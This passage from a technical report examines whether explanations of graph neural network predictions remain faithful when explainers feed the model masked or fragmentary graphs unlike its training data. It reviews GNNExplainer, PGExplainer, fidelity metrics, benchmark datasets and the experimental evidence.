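# Are explanations of graph neural network predictions faithful when the explained graphs differ from the training graphs?

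## How a graph neural network's prediction is explained after training

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between them. Chemists use such networks to predict properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other applications include social networks, fraud detection and healthcare. The network outputs a prediction but no reason for it. An explainer takes a trained network and one of its predictions, and tries to identify the small part of the graph that produced the prediction.

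Most explainers delete edges from the graph or reduce their weights to fractions, run the network on the altered graph, and compare the new prediction with the original one. But the network was trained on whole graphs with ordinary edges, so its response to an altered graph may have little to do with how it handled the original. This report uses "mismatch" to mean the difference in distribution between the training graphs and the graphs the model receives during explanation. Researchers disagree about how to correct the mismatch and about whether a corrected explanation still describes the same model.

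### Message passing

A graph $G$ has a feature vector $x_i$ for each node $i$ and an adjacency matrix $A$, whose entry $a_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. In a molecule, the feature vector records the type of atom. The network turns these features into a prediction by message passing, which *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks into three computations per layer. The layer first computes a message along each edge from the current vectors of the two nodes it joins. It then aggregates the messages that arrive at each node, and finally combines the result with the node's old vector to produce a new one. After three layers, a node's vector depends on everything within three steps of it.

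Two architectures recur throughout the work on explanation: the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Thomas Kipf and Max Welling, and the graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Keyulu Xu and colleagues. They differ in how they aggregate. Since explainers put fractional weights on edges, the update rules below let $a_{ij}$ take any value between 0 and 1. The GCN takes a normalised average:

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{(l)} \sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, h_j^{(l-1)}\Big), \qquad a_{ii}=1, \quad d_i = 1+\sum_{j\in N(i)} a_{ij}$$

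Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after layer $l$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W^{(l)}$ is a learned matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The GIN takes a plain sum and passes it through a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), with $\epsilon$ a fixed or learned number:

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{j\in N(i)} a_{ij}\, h_j^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

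Fading edges changes how much a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors contribute. In a graph where every node has three neighbours, the GCN at full weight gives a node's own vector and each neighbour's vector the same coefficient, 1/4. Setting every edge weight to 0.3 lowers the degree term $d_i$ from 4 to 1.9, raises the node's own coefficient to 0.53, and lowers each neighbour's to 0.16. In the GIN, the three neighbours together now contribute as much as 0.9 of a neighbour would at full weight, a number of neighbours that no node in an unweighted training set has.

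For graph classification, the network pools the node vectors into one by averaging or summing them, and a last layer converts that vector into a probability for each class. Below, $f$ is the target model, the trained network whose prediction needs explaining, and $f(G)$ denotes its class probabilities on graph $G$. Node classification can be treated as graph classification, because the neighbourhood that determines a node's prediction is itself a graph.

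### What counts as an explanation

The explanations considered here are post-hoc and instance-level. They are produced after training, with the model's parameters fixed, and each one concerns a single graph, whereas a model-level explanation describes a whole class. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as learning, for a trained model $f$ and a set of graphs, a function $\Psi$ that maps each graph $G$ to a compact subgraph that can "explain" $f(G)$. The two main explainers both need gradients through the model, and one also reads its internal node vectors, so the model is not quite the black box that the literature describes.

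A good explanation subgraph has two properties, sufficiency and minimality. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, write them as a constrained problem:

$$\min_\Psi\ \mathbb{E}_G\Big[d_{TV}\big(f(G),\ P(\hat Y \mid G_{exp}\subseteq G)\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_G\big[|\mathcal{E}_{exp}|\big]\le s$$

$G_{exp}$ is the explanation subgraph, $\mathcal{E}_{exp}$ its edges, $\hat Y$ the model's predicted label, $s$ an edge budget, and $d_{TV}$ the total variation distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. The second distribution describes what the model predicts across all the graphs that contain the explanation subgraph, not what it predicts for the subgraph alone. Under this definition, a chemical group is sufficient if molecules that contain it get much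 the same prediction as the molecule being explained.

Nobody can compute that average, because it requires the distribution of all graphs that contain the subgraph. Practice therefore replaces it with a single run of the model on the subgraph, and the standard objective becomes

$$\min_\psi \sum_{G} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(G),\, f(\Psi_\psi(G))\big) + \lambda\,\|\Psi_\psi(G)\|$$

where $\psi$ denotes the explainer's parameters. The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$ is small when the prediction on the masked graph matches the prediction on the original. The second term penalises the total weight of the edges that remain, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between agreement and size.

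The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues reaches the same conclusion using information theory. It starts from the graph information bottleneck, which looks for a subgraph $G'$ that minimises $I(G,G') - \alpha I(Y,G')$, so that $G'$ has little mutual information with the whole graph $G$ but much with the label $Y$. To evaluate the second term, existing methods need the probability of the label given the subgraph, which they get by feeding $G'$ to the target model. In both derivations, the mismatch comes from giving the model the subgraph in place of the whole graph.

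### GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, was the first general explainer for graph neural networks. It solves a separate optimisation problem for each prediction. The initial objective is to maximise the mutual information between the prediction and the explanation subgraph. Because the trained model is fixed, this is equivalent to minimising the uncertainty that remains in the prediction when the model receives only the subgraph.

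A graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ candidate subgraphs, far too many to try. In GNNExplainer, Ying and colleagues instead treat the subgraph as random and minimise the average uncertainty over draws. To save computation, they then replace the average over many subgraphs with one run on the average subgraph, where each edge has a fractional weight equal to its probability of being present. This gives a valid upper bound only if the model is convex, which neural networks are not. They acknowledge this and report that the procedure still tends to find good explanations.

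In practice the explainer learns a matrix $M$ of free numbers, one per edge, squashes each to between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result into the adjacency matrix. This is the soft mask. Gradient descent then minimises

$$-\log P_f\big(Y=\hat y \mid A\odot\sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the class that the model predicted for the original graph, $X$ holds the node features and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Two penalties accompany this loss. One is the sum of the mask's elements, which keeps the explanation small. The other is the entropy of each element, which is highest at 0.5 and so pushes weights towards 0 or 1. GNNExplainer can learn a second mask over node features in the same way. At the end it drops the edges with low weights, and what survives is the explanation subgraph. On synthetic data Ying and colleagues set the size of that subgraph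 to the size of the correct answer, and on real data to 10, so the pictures in the paper benefit from a hint that a user would rarely have.

PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced, learns one explainer for many graphs. A small neural network takes the target model's vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ for the two ends of an edge and outputs a score $\omega_{ij}$. The score corresponds to a probability $\theta_{ij} = \sigma(\omega_{ij})$ that the edge belongs to the explanation. Drawing each edge as present or absent with that probability would block gradients, so the method draws a fractional weight:

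$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \omega_{ij})/\tau\big), \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weight comes to 0 or 1. Suppose $\omega_{ij}=1$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and the random draw is $u=0.4$. The edge then gets a weight of 0.64 with $\tau=1$ and more than 0.99 with $\tau=0.1$. Low temperatures produce graphs in which nearly every edge is either present or absent, but the gradients are poor. High temperatures give better gradients but leave more edges with intermediate weights.

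For each training graph, PGExplainer samples several such weighted graphs, runs the target model on them and adjusts the scoring network to match the predictions to those on the original graph, using a cross-entropy loss. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reduces the loss to this cross-entropy and a sparsity penalty; Luo and colleagues also apply the entropy penalty from GNNExplainer. Once trained, the scoring network scores a new graph's edges in one pass, without further optimisation, and Luo and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer. The user then keeps the top-ranked edges as the subgraph.

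Both methods adjust the edge weights of a graph until the model's prediction on the weighted graph is right, and then form the final subgraph by keeping or dropping each edge. Neither method's loss includes the model's prediction on that subgraph. The entropy penalty brings the weighted graph closer to the final subgraph, but doesn't make them identical.

Some explainers, such as gradient methods, don't alter the graph. A gradient method measures how the model's loss would respond to a tiny change in each edge of the original graph. Ying and colleagues use one as a baseline but argue that gradients are poorly suited to graphs, because with discrete inputs they can be very large over very small intervals. Such methods avoid the mismatch when producing an explanation, but scoring that explanation by deleting edges reintroduces it.

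### The benchmark graphs

Researchers compare explainers on a small number of datasets in which the cause of the label is, at least nominally, known. Five of these datasets provide most of the numerical results in the debate about the mismatch between training graphs and explained graphs.

BA-2motifs is a synthetic dataset that Luo and colleagues built from Barabási–Albert graphs, which are random graphs that grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. Half of the graphs have a five-node "house" attached, and the other half have a five-node ring. The attached shape, called the motif, determines the graph's class. The paper's text gives 800 graphs, but its table gives 1,000, and later work uses 1,000.

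The other four datasets consist of molecules. MUTAG labels 4,337 molecules by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, and the accepted causes are the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂. Benzene labels molecules by whether they contain a benzene ring. Positive molecules contain both an alkane and a carbonyl group in Alkane-Carbonyl, and both fluoride atoms and a carbonyl group in Fluoride-Carbonyl.

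| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Average edges | Ground-truth explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 1,000 | 25 | about 26 | house or five-node ring |
| MUTAG | 4,337 | 30.3 | about 31 | NO₂ or NH₂ group |
| Benzene | 12,000 | 20.6 | about 22 | benzene ring |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 4,326 | 21.1 | about 22 | alkane and carbonyl groups |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 8,671 | 21.4 | about 23 | fluoride atoms and carbonyl group |

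The counts come from the 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, but the table halves every edge count except MUTAG's. The paper lists about 51 edges per graph for BA-2motifs, 44 to 45 for the last three datasets, and 30.77 for MUTAG. The larger figures appear to count every edge twice, once in each direction. If Benzene molecules had 43.65 bonds among 20.58 atoms, the average atom would have more than four bonds, which is more than carbon can form.

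### Two ways to score an explanation

When the cause of a label is known, ground-truth agreement measures whether the explainer found it. Ying and colleagues treat this as edge classification, with edges inside the motif as positives, all other edges as negatives, and the explainer's weights as prediction scores. The usual summary is the AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. For example, a graph with two motif edges and three other edges has six pairs of a motif edge and a non-motif edge. If the explainer orders five of the six correctly, the AUC-ROC is 0.83. Random weights give 0.5 on average, and a score below 0.5 means that the explainer tends to rank motif edges below the others. The AUC-ROC uses only the ranking of the edges, so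 it does not depend on the threshold applied to the soft mask.

Most real datasets have no motif to compare with, and there the standard measures are the fidelity scores. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define them as

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_Y - f(G - G_{exp})_Y\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_Y - f(G_{exp})_Y\big]$$

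where the subscript $Y$ picks out the probability of the graph's label. Fid+ is the fall in that probability when the explanation is removed and only the complement remains. Fid- is the fall when only the explanation is kept. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a Fid- near zero. If a model gives a molecule a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic, 0.40 without its NO₂ group and 0.90 for the group alone, then that molecule contributes 0.55 to Fid+ and 0.05 to Fid-.

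Fidelity scores don't account for the size of an explanation, so comparisons are meaningful only between explanations of similar size. Zheng and colleagues point out that an explainer that returns the whole graph gets the best possible scores. Computing the scores also requires running the model on fragments of graphs, so they can be affected by the same mismatch with the training graphs as the explainers being evaluated. Zheng and colleagues propose corrected versions for this reason.

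Faithfulness and ground-truth agreement are different properties, though papers often switch between them without saying so. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the target model relied on, and it agrees with the ground truth if it identifies what causes the label in the world. A model can predict the right label from other information, so a faithful explanation may not match the ground truth.

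Zheng and colleagues formally distinguish explainable classification tasks from explainable classifiers. A task is explainable if, once we know that a graph contains the explanation subgraph, the rest of the graph gives almost no further information about the true label $Y$. A classifier is explainable if the same holds for its predicted label $\hat Y$. Neither property implies the other. For example, a classifier that always outputs the same class is perfectly explainable by an empty subgraph on any task, including tasks that are not explainable.

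The two properties converge for accurate models if the explanation of a graph stays the same when other structure surrounds it. Under this assumption, Zheng and colleagues prove a bound for tasks with two classes. If a classifier has error rate $\epsilon$ and its explanation leaves $\zeta$ of information about the prediction unaccounted for, then an explanation within the same size limit leaves at most $\zeta + h(\epsilon)$ about the true label unaccounted for, where $h$ is the binary entropy function. The guarantee weakens quickly as errors rise. Chen and colleagues (2025) report 77.1% test accuracy for a GCN on MUTAG. At an error rate of 23%, $h$ is about 0.78 bits, and a two-class label carries at most 1 bit. The theorem therefore provides little support for treating a high AUC-ROC on MUTAG as proof of faithfulness.

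There is some evidence that MUTAG models do use another route. When Chen and colleagues faded the NO₂ and NH₂ edges and kept the others strong, their GCN still classified many molecules correctly, and they suggest that it may exploit background structure. An explainer that faithfully reported this background would score badly on AUC-ROC. (The test itself uses faded graphs, unlike anything in training, so it is suggestive at best.)

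The ground truth is also partly a convention. Ying and colleagues say GNNExplainer correctly finds the carbon ring and the NH₂ and NO₂ groups in a MUTAG molecule. Luo and colleagues exclude carbon rings from the ground truth because they occur in both classes, and count it as a mistake when GNNExplainer highlights the ring. They also score only the mutagenic molecules, because the harmless ones have no motif to find.

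### Three forms of the mismatch

"Distribution shift" has several meanings in this literature. Distinguishing them is useful because different repairs address different kinds of shift.

Structural shift means that the graphs are smaller than the training graphs or shaped differently. The NO₂ group in MUTAG has 2 edges, while the average molecule has about 31, so the group alone has about 6% of the edges in a normal input. Chen et al. (2024) state that MUTAG molecules usually contain hundreds of edges, but the dataset's statistics do not support this. The complement can also be unusual, even though it is nearly full-sized. For example, deleting the two NO₂ edges but keeping the atoms leaves two oxygen atoms bonded to nothing.

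Weight shift occurs when edges carry fractional weights but the training edges were only present or absent. The 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues describes a GCN that classifies a BA-2motifs graph correctly in its ordinary form but misclassifies it when the motif's edges are weighted 0.9 and the rest 0.3. The weighted graph still has every node and edge, and the weights favour the motif, much as a good soft mask would.

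A soft mask at first creates a problem with edge weights, but during optimisation it usually creates one with graph structure as well. The size penalty shrinks the explanation by pushing most of the mask towards zero, and an edge with weight 0.01 has nearly the same effect on message passing as a missing edge.

In population shift, the test graph comes from a different source than the training graphs. For example, a model may learn to tell houses from rings attached to Barabási–Albert graphs, and then receive the same houses and rings attached to trees. The rule that determines the label has not changed, and no explainer has altered the graph, but the model may already be wrong. A faithful explanation would then have to show what caused the error, so if the model had relied on the tree, highlighting the house would be unfaithful.

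## The case that the mismatch makes explanations unreliable

A graph neural network may classify almost every molecule in its test set correctly and still give an arbitrary prediction for a nitro group with nothing attached to it. Explainers depend on predictions for such fragments, and the case against them has four steps:

1. Training makes the target model accurate on graphs that resemble the training graphs, and only on those.
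2. Explanation subgraphs, their complements and soft-masked graphs do not resemble the training graphs.
3. The model's prediction for an explanation subgraph is therefore a poor estimate of how probable the label is, given that a graph contains that subgraph.
4. An explainer that minimises a loss built on this prediction can therefore settle on the wrong edges.

Zheng and colleagues make the first three claims as a criticism of fidelity scores. *MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) applies the same reasoning to the loss that explainers minimise. A short proof shows that accuracy on ordinary graphs does not guarantee accuracy on fragments, and experiments show that altered graphs are unusual and that some models predict badly on them. But the last step, that bad predictions lead explainers to choose the wrong edges, is mostly an inference.

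### Accuracy on typical graphs

For an accurate classifier, the output $f(G)$ is close to the true label distribution on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[d_{TV}\big(f(G),\ P(Y\mid G)\big)\big]\approx 0$$

The average weights each graph by its probability. If a set of graphs has a total probability of 0.001, replacing the model's outputs on that set with arbitrary ones changes the average by at most 0.001, because the total variation distance never exceeds 1. A fragment that never occurs as a complete graph has probability zero, so the model's output for it has no effect on the average.

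So test accuracy offers no guarantee for fragments. That is weaker than saying that the outputs for fragments are wrong. A network that has learned to detect nitro groups might detect an isolated one perfectly well. In their theorem about corrected fidelity scores, Zheng and colleagues bridge this gap with an assumption: the model agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

$$\Big(\frac{1}{d+1}\Big)^{\delta}$$

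where $d$ is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical graph, and $\delta$ sets how quickly reliability decays. A house motif has 6 edges and a BA-2motifs graph has about 26, so $d$ is about 20 for the house alone. With $\delta=0.1$ the model is right about 74% of the time, and with $\delta=0.5$ about 22%. The formula is plausible, but everything depends on $\delta$, and Zheng and colleagues don't estimate it from a trained network.

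They also construct a case in which failure is certain. Each graph has $n$ nodes and many random edges, and with probability $q$ it also contains a particular cycle through all $n$ nodes. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains the cycle and has a normal number of edges. The classifier applies exactly this rule, so it makes no mistakes. But it puts the cycle alone in class 0, because $n$ edges are far too few. The cycle is the correct explanation, yet its Fid+ and Fid- are both $q$, so their difference, which serves as an overall score, is 0.

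Zheng and colleagues state that a random selection of more than half the edges scores $2q-1$, which beats the correct explanation when $q$ exceeds 1/2. That figure looks mistaken. In a large graph, such a selection almost never includes the whole cycle, so it too has a Fid+ and a Fid- of $q$ and an overall score of 0. A tie still supports their point, because the score does not distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one. But the classifier in this example explicitly checks the number of edges, which trained networks need not do, so the example shows only that the failure is possible.

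### How prediction errors enter the loss

Zhang and colleagues object to the use of the model's prediction for the subgraph in place of the true label probability. A standard identity relates the resulting loss to $H(Y\mid G_{exp})$, the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the explanation subgraph:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(G_{exp})_Y\big] = H(Y\mid G_{exp}) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y\mid G_{exp})\,\big\|\,f(G_{exp})\big)\Big]$$

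The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Here it measures the model's error on the subgraph. An explainer can therefore lower its loss by finding more informative edges or by finding edges on which the model errs less. Between two subgraphs of the same size, it selects the wrong one whenever the model's extra error on the right one exceeds the extra information the right one contains.

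This condition makes the argument testable. The model's errors have to differ between candidate subgraphs by enough to reverse the order of their losses. Errors that are the same for every subgraph raise all the losses equally, so the order stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues expect the mismatch to do the most damage where the boundary between classes is tight, as in MUTAG, and little on simple synthetic data with a wide margin. Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 paper introduces STORE, a method for retraining the model on reweighted graphs, extend the criticism to the gradients that guide the explainer. They say these gradients "may be unstable and unreliable" on masked graphs, but do not report measuring them.

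### Fractional weights inside a network

With soft masks, the update rule of a GCN shows directly how unusual the input has become. Take a node with $k$ edges of weight $w$, and suppose that its neighbours have the same weighted degree. The layer averages the node's own vector with those of its neighbours, and the node's own share of the average is

$$\frac{1}{1+kw}$$

In an unweighted graph, $w=1$ and a connected node has at least one edge, so its own share is at most 1/2. Fading the edges of a three-edge node to 0.3 raises its share from 1/4 to 0.53, which exceeds this limit. A three-edge node exceeds the limit whenever its edge weights are below 1/3, and a one-edge node exceeds it with any fading. At a weight of 0.05, the three-edge node has a share of 0.87 and behaves almost as if it had no neighbours.

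The effect compounds over layers. If we ignore the learned matrices and the ReLU, the fraction of a node's initial vector that stays at the node through three layers is $(1/4)^3$, or 1.6%, at full weight and 15% at a weight of 0.3.

The GIN sums messages instead of averaging them. With $\epsilon=0$ and the same fading, the ratio between a node's weight and the total weight of its three neighbours is 1 to 0.9, as in the GCN, but the coefficients now add up to 1.9 instead of 4. The next layer therefore receives a vector of unusual size as well as an unusual mixture. Some GCN software produces a similar result because it multiplies the messages by the mask but normalises by the original degrees. The coefficients of the three-edge node then add up to 0.475 instead of 1.

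In BA-2motifs, every node starts with the same vector of ten ones, so the first layer can distinguish nodes only by the sum of the coefficients it applies to each node and its neighbours. This sum depends on the degrees of those nodes. For example, if a hub is joined to ten nodes that have no other edges, the hub's coefficients add up to 3.1 times those of an outer node at full edge weight. The ratio falls to 1.7 when every edge has weight 0.3, and to 1.07 at 0.05. Reducing all the edge weights equally therefore removes most of the information about structure that this network receives, even though every edge is still in the graph.

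Edges can also affect a prediction for reasons unrelated to the information they carry. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) warn that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when nodes have few, and that many edges may serve only to keep the normalisation at its usual level. Deleting such an edge changes the prediction, so an explainer could mistake the edge for a reason behind the prediction. Their method, GraphMask, replaces the message along a discarded edge with a learned constant vector, so the number of messages stays the same.

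### Predictions on fragments and faded graphs

Experiments are needed to show how a trained network responds to these unusual inputs. In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) fed trained models only the correct explanation subgraph. One dataset, TR3, has 3,000 graphs, each made of a random tree joined to a motif shaped like a house, a cycle or a crane. The probability of the correct class averaged 0.958 for whole graphs and 0.438 for the motif alone, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three classes. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, the probability fell from 0.982 to 0.408.

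One TR3 graph shows how such errors could make an explainer rank the wrong subgraph first. The model gave the house motif alone a 0.21 probability of being a house, and gave another subgraph with less of the relevant structure a probability of 0.70. The losses are $-\log 0.21 = 1.56$ and $-\log 0.70 = 0.36$. An explainer that minimised this loss would choose the wrong subgraph unless the size penalty made up the difference. Wu and colleagues picked this graph as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often the order reverses.

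In a more systematic comparison, they ranked six explainers by the model's predictions on the selected subgraphs, and again by precision, the share of selected edges that belong to the correct motif. The rank correlation between the two was 0.011 on TR3 and −0.142 on the digit graphs, so the model's predictions were almost useless for identifying the better explainer. On TR3, the model classified many different fragments as cycles. On Graph-SST2, a set of sentences converted to graphs, 70 volunteers judged the explanations, and the correlation between their ranking and the prediction-based one was 0.657. Wu and colleagues consider the problem minor on that dataset, so its severity evidently depends on the data and the model.

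Zheng and colleagues report two cases. For one MUTAG molecule, keeping only the correct chemical group lowered the probability of the label by 0.627. Keeping a deliberately misleading subgraph, which differed from the correct one by ten edits, raised the probability by 0.030. For a BA-2motifs graph, keeping or removing either the motif or a misleading subgraph changed the probability by no more than 0.052.

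The BA-2motifs case resembles the cycles in TR3. The model seems to have a default class that it assigns to almost any fragment. If so, nearly every subgraph of a graph from that class preserves the prediction, which gives the explainer little basis for choosing among them. In a graph from another class, hardly any small subgraph would preserve the prediction.

For soft masks, the main evidence is a set of heat maps by Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained GCNs on unweighted graphs from BA-2motifs, MUTAG and Fluoride-Carbonyl. They then gave all the ground-truth edges one weight and all the other edges another, varied both weights, and plotted the classification accuracy. Accuracy was high when both weights were near 1. It fell sharply when the ground-truth edges kept a high weight and the other edges' weight was lowered, which is how a successful explainer changes a graph. Real masks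 give each edge its own weight, so the maps cover only a small, though relevant, part of the range of graphs that an explainer produces.

MUTAG was an exception to the general pattern. Its model also stayed accurate when the NO₂ and NH₂ edges were faint, which led to the suspicion that it relies on background structure. Part of this result may have a simpler explanation, because most harmless molecules lack these groups, so fading the groups changes neither those molecules nor the model's accuracy on them. A heat map for mutagenic molecules alone would separate the two explanations.

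Zheng and colleagues also measured how far fragments lie from whole graphs, without using the target model. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce the adjacency matrix of each BA-2motifs graph to two numbers. The training data included the original graphs, the correct explanation subgraphs and their complements. In a plot of the two numbers, the subgraphs and complements both lay clearly apart from the original graphs.

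They then removed increasing shares of the motif's edges and computed the KL divergence from the original graphs. It was small with 10% of the edges removed and large with all of them removed. When they instead started with the motif alone, the divergence was large at first and small once they had restored 90% of the background. The paper gives these values only as curves.

The analysis confirms structural shift on one synthetic dataset. Its strength is hard to judge, because an isolated house has about a quarter of the edges of a normal graph, and almost any measure that responds to the number of edges would separate the two. The autoencoder's input also lists the nodes of the adjacency matrix in a fixed order, while a graph neural network's output doesn't depend on node order. The analysis includes no soft masks, so it doesn't test for weight shift.

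### Evidence from graphs of different sizes

Work on size generalisation gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble, though mostly in the opposite direction. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) studies networks trained on small graphs and applied to large ones. In graphs that grow by preferential attachment, the highest degree rises with graph size, so large graphs contain local patterns that small ones lack. The paper proves that even a small difference in the distribution of local patterns can allow parameter settings that fit the small graphs as well as possible but fail on the large ones.

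The proof doesn't cover going from large graphs to small ones, which is what explanation does. It shows that bad settings exist, but not that training finds them. The warning by Schlichtkrull and colleagues about nodes with few neighbours does apply to explanation, but they don't test it separately.

Cutting out a motif leaves some local patterns intact. When a house is extracted whole from a BA-2motifs graph, most of its nodes keep all their immediate neighbours. The larger change comes at the pooling step, through the vectors of the 20 background nodes. Wu and colleagues define the subgraph as the selected edges and their endpoints, so these vectors disappear. Zhang and colleagues mask edges but keep every node, so the vectors become those of isolated nodes. Results for "the subgraph alone" may therefore refer to quite different inputs.

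### Who identified which shift

Several papers claim to be the first to point out the problem. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), is the earliest work discussed here on structural shift. They examined occlusion, which deletes each edge in turn and records the change in the prediction. In a network trained to detect cliques (groups of nodes all joined to each other), occlusion gave the highest importance to an edge outside any clique. Deleting that edge split the graph in two, and the network had trained only on connected graphs. Faber and colleagues concluded that explanations should use only graphs consistent with the training distribution. They also compared the failure to an adversarial attack, in which a small, deliberate change to an input produces a wrong prediction.

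Wu and colleagues cite this paper for the general problem and claim to be the first to study it in the evaluation of explanations. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they were pointing out "for the first time" how prevalent the shift is in the most popular explanation framework. Zheng and colleagues used similar language about fidelity scores that year. In 2024, Chen and colleagues treated structural shift as an established issue and cited sources for it.

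Separate papers discuss weight shift. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes an "introduced evidence" problem with soft masks, in which the fractional weights themselves add something to the input. According to the survey, GNNExplainer cannot avoid the problem because its masks stay soft despite the entropy penalty, PGExplainer largely eases it, and ZORRO avoids it by using hard masks. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) divides the methods the same way and classes PGExplainer's masks as approximately discrete. *Illuminati* (2023), a cybersecurity paper, also says that continuous scores add unexpected noise. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which presents a method for knowledge graphs, explores the limits of using the original network to judge soft-masked graphs and proposes a different evaluator.

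Schlichtkrull and colleagues raised a related concern in 2020, that any non-zero weight can leak information. An edge with weight 0.01 may still influence the prediction even though the explainer marked it as unimportant. This leakage would be a problem even for a model trained on weighted graphs.

Chen and colleagues (2025) say that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on graph explanation had explicitly identified the shift that soft masks cause. This claim is defensible if they mean that no one had contrasted unweighted training graphs with weighted explanation graphs and measured accuracy across a range of weights, but the concern about fractional weights was already about five years old.

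### From wrong predictions to wrong rankings

A fall in accuracy on masked graphs does not by itself show that the explainer ranks edges wrongly. A small example makes the gap visible. Let $m$ be the weight on all the motif edges and $b$ the weight on all the background edges, and suppose that the model's score for the correct class is

$$z = 2m + b - 2.5$$

with the sigmoid function converting $z$ to a probability. For the whole graph, $z=0.5$ and the probability is 0.62, so the prediction is right. At $m=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, the probability is 0.40 and the prediction is wrong, just as in the BA-2motifs example of Chen and colleagues.

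An explainer that minimises the negative log of this probability plus a size penalty of $m+b$ reaches its minimum at $m=1$ and $b=0$. The probability there is only 0.38, so the model still misclassifies the graph, but the explainer has kept every motif edge and discarded the rest, for an AUC-ROC of 1. Fading lowers the score overall, but a motif edge still adds more to it than a background edge does. The ranking goes wrong only if fading changes which edges add more. This happens with the classifier that rejects any graph with too few edges, because near the bare cycle no single edge changes its output. The heat maps show where predictions fail, but not whether the ranking of edges also goes wrong there.

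Across datasets, the size of the shift is a poor guide to the quality of the explanations, though the comparisons are rough because the datasets differ in other ways. On BA-Shapes, a node-classification dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that the correct subgraphs were far from the whole graphs in the model's internal representation, yet PGExplainer reached an AUC-ROC of 0.999. On Tree-Circles, where the subgraphs and whole graphs nearly coincided, it reached 0.762. PGExplainer also did better on MUTAG (0.843) than on the synthetic BA-2motifs (0.679), the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues had predicted from the margins between classes.

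In the GCN experiments of Chen and colleagues (2025), GNNExplainer did worse than PGExplainer on three datasets but better on MUTAG (0.707 against 0.533) and Benzene (0.604 against 0.541). If fractional weights were the main source of error, GNNExplainer should generally do worse, because its masks are softer.

In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues trained ten GCNs per dataset from different random seeds and explained each one. PGExplainer's AUC-ROC on BA-2motifs averaged 0.672 with a standard deviation of 0.326, so its explanations were excellent for some models and very bad for others. They suggest that the models differ in how robust they are to the shift. If so, the models that stay accurate on faded graphs should be the ones with good explanations. Checking this would be a more direct test, but they don't report the relation.

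Explanations can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the mismatch. Faber and colleagues trained a GCN to distinguish trees with cycles attached from trees with cliques attached, and it reached 99% test accuracy. They measured what share of each explainer's top-ranked edges belonged to the cycle or clique. On graphs with cycles, GNNExplainer scored 0.43 and occlusion 0.39, against 0.41 for random guessing. Sensitivity analysis scored 0.36, even though it takes gradients at the original graph without altering it. The scores may be low because the network detects cliques and assigns everything else to the cycle class, so it has no cycle detector for an explainer to find.

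Schlichtkrull and colleagues give a cleaner example, in which the model must decide whether a star-shaped graph has more black edges than blue ones. The correct explanation consists of all the black and blue edges, but GNNExplainer kept a single black edge. All the edges it selected were relevant, but it found only 16.8% of the relevant edges. An exhaustive search for the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction found 16.7%. A graph with one black edge does have more black edges than blue, so the model's prediction for that fragment is correct. These searches miss relevant edges because they look for the smallest sufficient subgraph of each graph separately, and they would still miss them if the model classified every fragment correctly.

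## Changing the graph so that it resembles the training data

The mismatch arose when explainers replaced an average over whole graphs that contain the explanation subgraph with a single run of the model on the subgraph alone. One group of methods addresses this by adding nodes and edges around the subgraph until the result resembles a training graph, then running the unchanged target model on that graph.

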